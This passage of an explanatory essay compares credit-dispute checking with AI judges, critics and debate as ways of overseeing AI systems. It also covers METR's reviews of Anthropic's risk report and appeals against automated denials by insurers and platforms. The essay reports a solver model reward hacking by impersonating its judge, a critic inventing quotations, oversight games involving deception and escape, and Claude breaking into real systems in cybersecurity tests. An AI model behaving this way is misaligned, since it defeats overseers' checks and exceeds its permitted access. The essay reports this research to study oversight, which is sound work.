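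An answer key gives the judge evidence that the model it checks didn't have. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials and found that access to the key largely determined how well they graded. With the key, the small model Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.6 percent of correct ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones, it accepted more answers by mistake than it rejected by mistake, and so put the accuracy of the systems it graded at 25.2 percent when it was 20.4 percent.

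That 10.3 percent is a false verification rate, and nobody has published one for credit disputes. The researchers could measure it because they had computed the correct answers independently.

Judges do not always use an answer key properly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct keys with different answers and found that judges tended to follow what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the key. Such a judge could reject a correct but surprising answer even when it matches the key. Judges can also follow a wrong key. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave five AI markers false solutions to physics questions. On five questions, all the markers then gave zero to answers that a human had given full marks.

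### When AI reviewers do better than people

Shared errors would matter less if human reviewers did worse in other respects, and on some tasks they do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60 percent of the time, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had.

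The same study found that two AI reviewers of a paper shared 21 percent of their criticisms, while two human reviewers shared 3 percent. One AI reviewer may therefore be a better addition to a human panel than another person, but a second and third AI reviewer add less. An editor who replaced three people with three AI models could get better individual reviews and still miss more problems overall.

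A much larger trial had similar results. The organizers of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 per paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, surveyed authors and reviewers, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinions are weaker evidence than the scientists' ratings.

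People are also an imperfect standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58 percent. A judge's disagreement with one expert may therefore not be an error, though the test covered just ten pairs of reports.

Most of this evidence concerns AI reviewing human work, where the reviewer and the author have little reason to make the same mistakes. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, compared AI grading of human-written and AI-written answers. Measured against an expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini met the standard for replacing a human grader on answers written by people, but not on answers written by AI. Shared errors could explain the difference, but AI-written answers may also be harder to grade because they are fluent even when they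 get the law wrong.

In mathematics, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that one AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2 percent of AI answers to university-level proof problems, while human experts passed 67.7 percent. If the experts were right, the judge approved at least 22.5 of the 32.3 percent that deserved to fail, a false verification rate of about 70 percent or more. Other judges in the study also tended to be more lenient than the experts. In abstract areas of mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5's average scores were up to 0.18 higher than the experts'.

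## Can debate, critique and AI feedback avoid the same failures?

An AI judge that works alone has to find every error itself, and it often shares the errors of the model it grades. Researchers have tried to help it by giving it written principles, by adding a critic that looks for flaws, or by having two models argue in front of it. The credit record suggests four questions to ask of each method:

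- Does the checker see the full evidence? Furnishers often received a code and no documents.
- Does it have a source of its own? Furnishers usually checked the records that the entry came from, and bureaus relied on furnishers.
- Can it overturn the result? Equifax accepted most furnishers' answers without review, even when a consumer's documents contradicted them.
- Does anyone learn when it was wrong? In a bureau's files, a wrongly rejected dispute looks like any other closed case.

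### AI feedback in training

Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, for instance that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. The model then gives two answers to each of many prompts, and an AI judge picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer uses these choices to train a scoring model. Finally, the model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common.

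People still write the principles but no longer have to grade each answer for harm. But the model may learn whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this failure on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge had no list of principles and only decided whether the final answer was right. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

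The solver improved at first, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Nobody had retrained the judge, but it came closer to approving whatever it was given because of what the solver had learned to write. A developer who tested the judge only before the solver's training began would have missed the problem. The eight votes didn't help either, because they all shared the same weakness.

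The researchers also showed the judge two solutions at once, which is closer to Bai's method. The solver exploited the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

This kind of AI feedback does better than the credit system on two of the four questions. The judge saw the whole problem and the solver's full written solution, though not its hidden reasoning, and its votes directly changed what the solver learned. But the judge had no source of its own to check the solution against. It could only redo the calculation, and it solved about two-thirds of the problems when working alone. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the answer key. A developer training a model to summarize long documents would have no answer key, so they would see the reward going up and not know when to stop training.

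### A critic that looks for flaws

With a critic, one model answers, another looks for flaws in the answer, and a person or an AI judge considers both before deciding. An objection can make the judge's job much easier. For example, if the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check that input instead of searching the whole program.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared these verdicts with the judge's verdicts when it saw only what the proposer wrote. Their score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so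 a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false verification rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. So a critic can reduce the error that matters most in a credit dispute.

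Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. The judge also checked the answer itself much less often after receiving a critique. This resembles a bureau that stops investigating when the furnisher replies. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models.

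A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. This makes oversight cheaper, and it means a developer can test in advance whether a critic is worth having by measuring whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

A critic doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), strong models did better on reasoning and alignment tasks after revising their answers in response to critiques from weaker models, even compared with making more attempts. Poor critiques reduced the gain. But good critiques helped even when they weren't necessarily written for the answer being revised, so part of the benefit may have come from general advice, which wouldn't show that the critic could find a particular error.

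Models can struggle to find an error even under favorable conditions. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine learning research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order in which they saw the proposals affected their choices. A real reviewer has no copy without the flaw to compare against, and a real proposal may have several weaknesses.

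A critic that finds the error still has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. People who sent receipts to credit bureaus had similar difficulty persuading the bureaus.

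### Debate and the cost of lying

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models give competing answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A person or a weaker model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The central assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw.

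*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as described. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the argument by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

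The assumption fails if a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in its argument from everyone. It can do this by breaking an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in experiments with people before theorists tried to solve it.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, and the conclusion holds only if every step is right. The conclusion then has only a 37 percent chance of holding. But no single step looks suspicious, so an opponent who has to point to the faulty step will probably lose.

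Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore change the opponent's job. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator never has to find the flaw, because if neither side can tell where it is, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't reliably show that any is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator, with computation comparable to the prover's, can win on average against a dishonest prover.

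An honest prover, however, needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities don't greatly affect the conclusion. The 100-step argument is unstable because if the estimator lowers each probability from 99 to 98 percent, the chance that the conclusion holds falls from 37 to 13 percent. An argument that needs only 90 of 100 tests to be reliable would hardly be affected.

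If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when its claim is true. The FCRA's rule on unverifiable entries likewise excludes some true claims to keep out false ones.

The result is a mathematical proof about idealized debaters. It assumes that a person's judgments about the smallest claims are a sound basis for the rest. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

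### What happens as the gap widens

Debate matters most when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how performance depends on that gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

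An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win about one game in 11. But a model's skill at a given kind of oversight can differ from its general ability, so the researchers had many models play four oversight games and fitted a curve linking general ability to skill in each game.

Oversight worked best in debate. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, its estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three games, in which the overseer looked for a deceptive player, a backdoor in a program or an AI trying to escape. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, the ability of judges and debaters made little difference.

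A success rate of about half is far too low for a system that could do serious harm, and it fell further as the gap grew. A developer could divide a large gap into smaller steps by using each trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one. But every step has to succeed, and with ten steps that each work 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues also assumed that debaters oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

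### Training with an opponent

Most debate experiments have tested finished models. Kenton and colleagues also trained models to debate, using the same mathematics problems and judge as their test of AI feedback. The solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge voted. If the solver received 75 percent of the votes, the critic received a reward of 25 percent. The same model learned both roles.

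| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the AI judge and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic than with the judge alone, where it fell as the solver learned to exploit the judge. The solver also stopped impersonating the judge once there was a critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't require good timing is valuable.

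The critic caused problems too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long text. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite similar work by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

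A word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. The credit dispute form has the same weakness, since it limits the consumer's explanation to 255 characters. A longer form would have given furnishers more useful information, but longer critiques made this judge easier to fool.

Instructions had little effect on the critic once training was under way. Some versions of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. With these prompts, it often conceded early in training but rarely later, and it ended up picking at ambiguous wording just as much as a critic told to attack. Its reward for the solver losing outweighed the prompt. Training also overrode the prompt when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, this time with a good result, as the solver's accuracy rose to about its usual peak. This was an easy test, because overriding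 a prompt is probably easier than removing a goal that a model acquired in training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique is usually enough. Extra rounds may be worthwhile only when the judge can't work out the answer itself. But the solver's replies to the critic relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

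### People benefit more than weaker models

People can get useful help from an unreliable model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who worked with an error-prone chatbot did much better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. For each of ten aspects of a subject, they wrote one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each human judge saw one debate and chose a statement before and after it. About half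 of the judges began with a mistaken view of the subject. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Panels of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
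| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people but one-sided advice did not, which supports the idea that a judge needs to hear an objection. But 57.6 percent accuracy is a modest result, since guessing would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also believe the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

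The AI judges' results are harder to interpret because the judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance. In most settings, debate didn't give the AI judges a comparable gain, and adding more AI judges did not help significantly. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those who started in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those who started in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in more diverse panels.

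Kenton and colleagues report results more favorable to AI judges, but they tested whether training against a critic stops a solver from exploiting a judge, whereas Carro and colleagues tested whether hearing a debate improves a verdict. A weak judge could gain little from any one debate and still be much harder to exploit over a long training run.

### How these methods differ from credit disputes

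The case for these methods rests partly on incentives. A furnisher gains little by finding a mistake in its own records, and a bureau that challenges a furnisher may lose a customer, whereas a critic is rewarded for finding the solver's mistakes. AI judges can also read every page of a long file, while TransUnion had 171 workers for 38 million disputed items. Each check costs so little that a developer can repeat it with another critic or judge, which no bureau could afford to do by hand.

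The experiments show that each of these advantages has a limit. A critic with an incentive to object will object to right answers too. A consumer's dispute carries some information because most people don't bother to dispute entries they know are right. Objections from a trained critic that almost never concedes lack this information, so the judge has to evaluate each one on its merits. Reading a document doesn't guarantee checking it carefully, as the shrinking evaluations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed. When the critic and the solver are the same model, correlated errors can make both miss the same flaw.

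The largest difference from the credit system is that, in these experiments, the problem itself usually contained everything needed to find the error. If two models debated Carmen Dixon-Rollins's settled rent debt using only the form that TransUnion sent, the critic would have no evidence to argue from. With her money order receipt, it could narrow the dispute to whether the landlord had accepted $530 as full settlement. That would be a big improvement on a ticked box, but somebody would still have to ask the landlord.

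Debate can therefore turn a vague dispute into a precise question without supplying the fact that answers it. A precise question may be all a judge needs if the fact is easy to look up, like a software version or a bankruptcy record. Otherwise, two eloquent models may only make the judge more confident. Most of the favorable evidence for AI judges comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, where answers can be checked. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a judge may have much more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

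### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Debate and trained critics are still largely experimental, but developers already use AI to monitor their models as they work. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. The company says that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent harm from less severe misalignment. The report also describes Anthropic's automated monitoring and includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment.

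Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities, and less to the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

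If limited ability keeps the risk low, the finding becomes less reassuring with every more capable model. And if Anthropic's methods would have rated the risk "low" even when it was higher, the rating is weak evidence, like "verified" from a credit bureau that approves entries without checking them. Jurkovic and colleagues showed that they couldn't rely on the methods, but not that the methods were this bad.

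Their own review does better on some of the four questions than on others. They read the internal version of the report, which contained more than the public version, but they relied solely on that document and described their review as relatively lightweight. They therefore had no independent evidence about the models' behavior. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its feedback.

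METR had much better access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public could see less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, while Equifax's letters gave no such explanation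 for consumers' rejected documents.

Outside review also helped expose a gap in one of Anthropic's searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

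Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a useful test of the new search, but four cases are too few to estimate how many it would miss. Claude also reviewed only the flagged records, so it could not catch any incidents the first scan missed.

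## What happens when AI decides people's complaints?

Credit bureaus might be a special case, because their main customers are lenders, not the people in their files. Health insurers, ride-hailing companies and social networks deal directly with the people they turn down, which should give them more reason to get decisions right. All three use software to reject or remove people in large numbers and let them object afterwards.

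### A denial every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify certain tests and treatments. Its PXDX system compares each claim with the list and flags mismatches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

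Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was built to pay for routine screenings faster, and that it reviews claims only after treatment, so nobody is refused care.

The speed made small claims worth denying. Former executives said that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Even at $200 each, proper reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. The doctor who developed the system argued that it caught only claims Cigna had a right to refuse. That may be true of many of them, but the system never opens the file, so it can't identify the exceptions.

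Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier documented deficiency, although documenting one would almost certainly have required a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so consulting a file doesn't guarantee a sensible decision.

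Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge let part of the case continue but accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim PXDX had denied their treatment. Patients often can't tell which process rejected their claims. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. At that point, no court had decided whether the practice was lawful.

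### A forecast of when a patient will go home

The best-known suit concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. In 2024 these plans decided nearly 53 million requests for advance approval of care and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). These figures include decisions made by people as well as by software.

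UnitedHealth's naviHealth business uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, based on a comparison with about six million earlier patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lawsuit's lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the tool's forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

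UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool's forecast to help set each patient's review dates.

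Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the tool predicts a 17-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. The doctor who decides whether the patient should leave may never see the forecast, but it has determined when the review happens. If the coordinator has a target to meet, that target may also affect which cases reach the doctor.

The court has dismissed most of the claims. The remaining case is mainly about whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board, but not the tool's data, rules or source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial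 rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict, but the increase doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong.

The plaintiffs seek damages mainly on the theory that customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised human review (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). They could therefore win without proving how many patients needed more care. As of August 2026, the court had not decided whether they could sue as a class.

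Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, not an algorithm alone, to make any denial based on medical necessity. By contrast, the federal government began testing AI review of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. The companies running the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent, but a clinician must confirm each denial.

### Drivers whose accounts disappear

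Ride-hailing drivers who lose their accounts lose their jobs. Uber uses software to look for patterns that suggest fraud, and it told several drivers in Britain and Portugal that it had closed their accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts.

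Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's findings. A lower court accepted this, but on April 4, 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it. The court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner worked on the case. It also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold the information drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to the EU agency Eurofound. Six months later, a court found that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalties (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*).

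These cases concern only a few people, so they don't show how many drivers Uber removes, how many object, or how many it takes back. But they establish that a company cannot satisfy the law just by naming an employee who looked at the case.

The EU has since set a stricter rule in its 2024 Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to tell whether the human decisions will be less symbolic than Uber's.

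### Forty-five million complaints in six months

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their post, suspend their account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform or take the case to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that people appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

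The reversal rate has probably risen. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, using the platforms' reports, that the largest platforms reversed themselves on 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rates range from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions that stopped people from complaining, on the grounds that their complaints were "manifestly unfounded." That could mean YouTube gets an unusual number of worthless complaints, or that it has a low opinion of complaints in general, the same doubt that Equifax's rule against third disputes raised.

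Very few people go on to an independent body. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes in those six months and ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of them, up from 52 percent in the first half of 2025.

Platforms may have become worse at moderation, but there is a duller explanation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025. It asks the platform for the content that caused the suspension, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it can decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for April 2025 to March 2026:

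| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Platform sent nothing, user won by default | 7,378 |
| Reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewers saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |

Users won 88 percent of all cases. When reviewers saw the content, users won 59 percent of cases, and only 35 percent of those about suspended accounts. The 35 percent figure is based on fewer than 150 cases out of more than 5,000, because platforms rarely sent the content.

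If a credit dispute goes unanswered, the disputed entry is deleted, but Appeals Centre Europe can only send the platform a non-binding decision. Some users win and their accounts still stay closed, and the organization hears from frustrated people in this position every week.

Appeals Centre Europe's latest figures are higher. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) records 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. When reviewers could see the content, they overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. The mix of disputes may have changed, so the increase doesn't prove that platforms became less accurate.

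Some faults in platforms' own complaint systems resemble those in credit report disputes. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it hard for people to explain an appeal or attach evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denied breaking the law. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). People must be able to start reporting illegal content within two clicks, whereas reporting it used to take between 11 and 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they don't solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

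### Why winning appeals doesn't reveal the error rate

Reversal rates are easy to quote and easy to misread. The figures below come from the sources already described:

| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PXDX denials | 5% (Cigna's estimate) | – |
| Denials linked to nH Predict (alleged) | about 0.2% | about 90% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
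| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Large platforms in the EU, late 2025 | – | 39.1% |

News stories and social media posts often describe nH Predict as having a 90 percent error rate. Potter explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth allegedly reversed. At an appeal rate of 0.2 percent, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviews the other 99,800. If all of those denials were right, the error rate would be about 0.2 percent, and if all were wrong, it would be nearly 100 percent.

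The Medicare Advantage figures narrow this range only a little. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients or their doctors appeal 115 and win about 93, at least in part, while 885 go unchallenged. The 93 were not necessarily all mistakes, because KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal. In a 2023 letter quoted by ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee raised the possibility that PXDX was making patients pay for care their policies covered, if the reversal rates of around 80 percent in private Medicare plans were typical of Cigna. She could be right, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied.

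Someone with strong evidence or a sympathetic doctor is more likely to appeal, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients may be least able to fight a denial, and a person with a good case may decide that a $350 bill isn't worth seven months of letters, both of which would lower the reversal rate.

In the second half of 2025, software acted on 93.8 percent of the content that broke TikTok's rules with no human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. Yet Maynard finds that TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions people complained about. Both figures can be true. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 24 people complain, along with 23 whose posts did break the rules, and TikTok judges every complaint correctly, it will reverse about 46.5 percent of the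 decisions people complained about. But if the "later checks" were mainly appeals, the 97.6 percent figure would count every unchallenged wrong removal as correct.

Appeals leave the false verification rate in credit disputes hidden in the same way.

### When people catch a machine's mistakes

Cigna, UnitedHealth and Uber all responded to critics by citing their human reviewers. Whether this is reassuring depends on what reviewers do when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have studied this since long before language models existed.

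In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the important events. Those with an aid that usually alerted them responded to only 59 percent of the events it missed, although the instruments showed those events just as clearly.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

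Human reviewers did better at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault caused a tool to show incorrect risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. Unlike a Cigna doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds, these workers had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had their own reasons to doubt the score.

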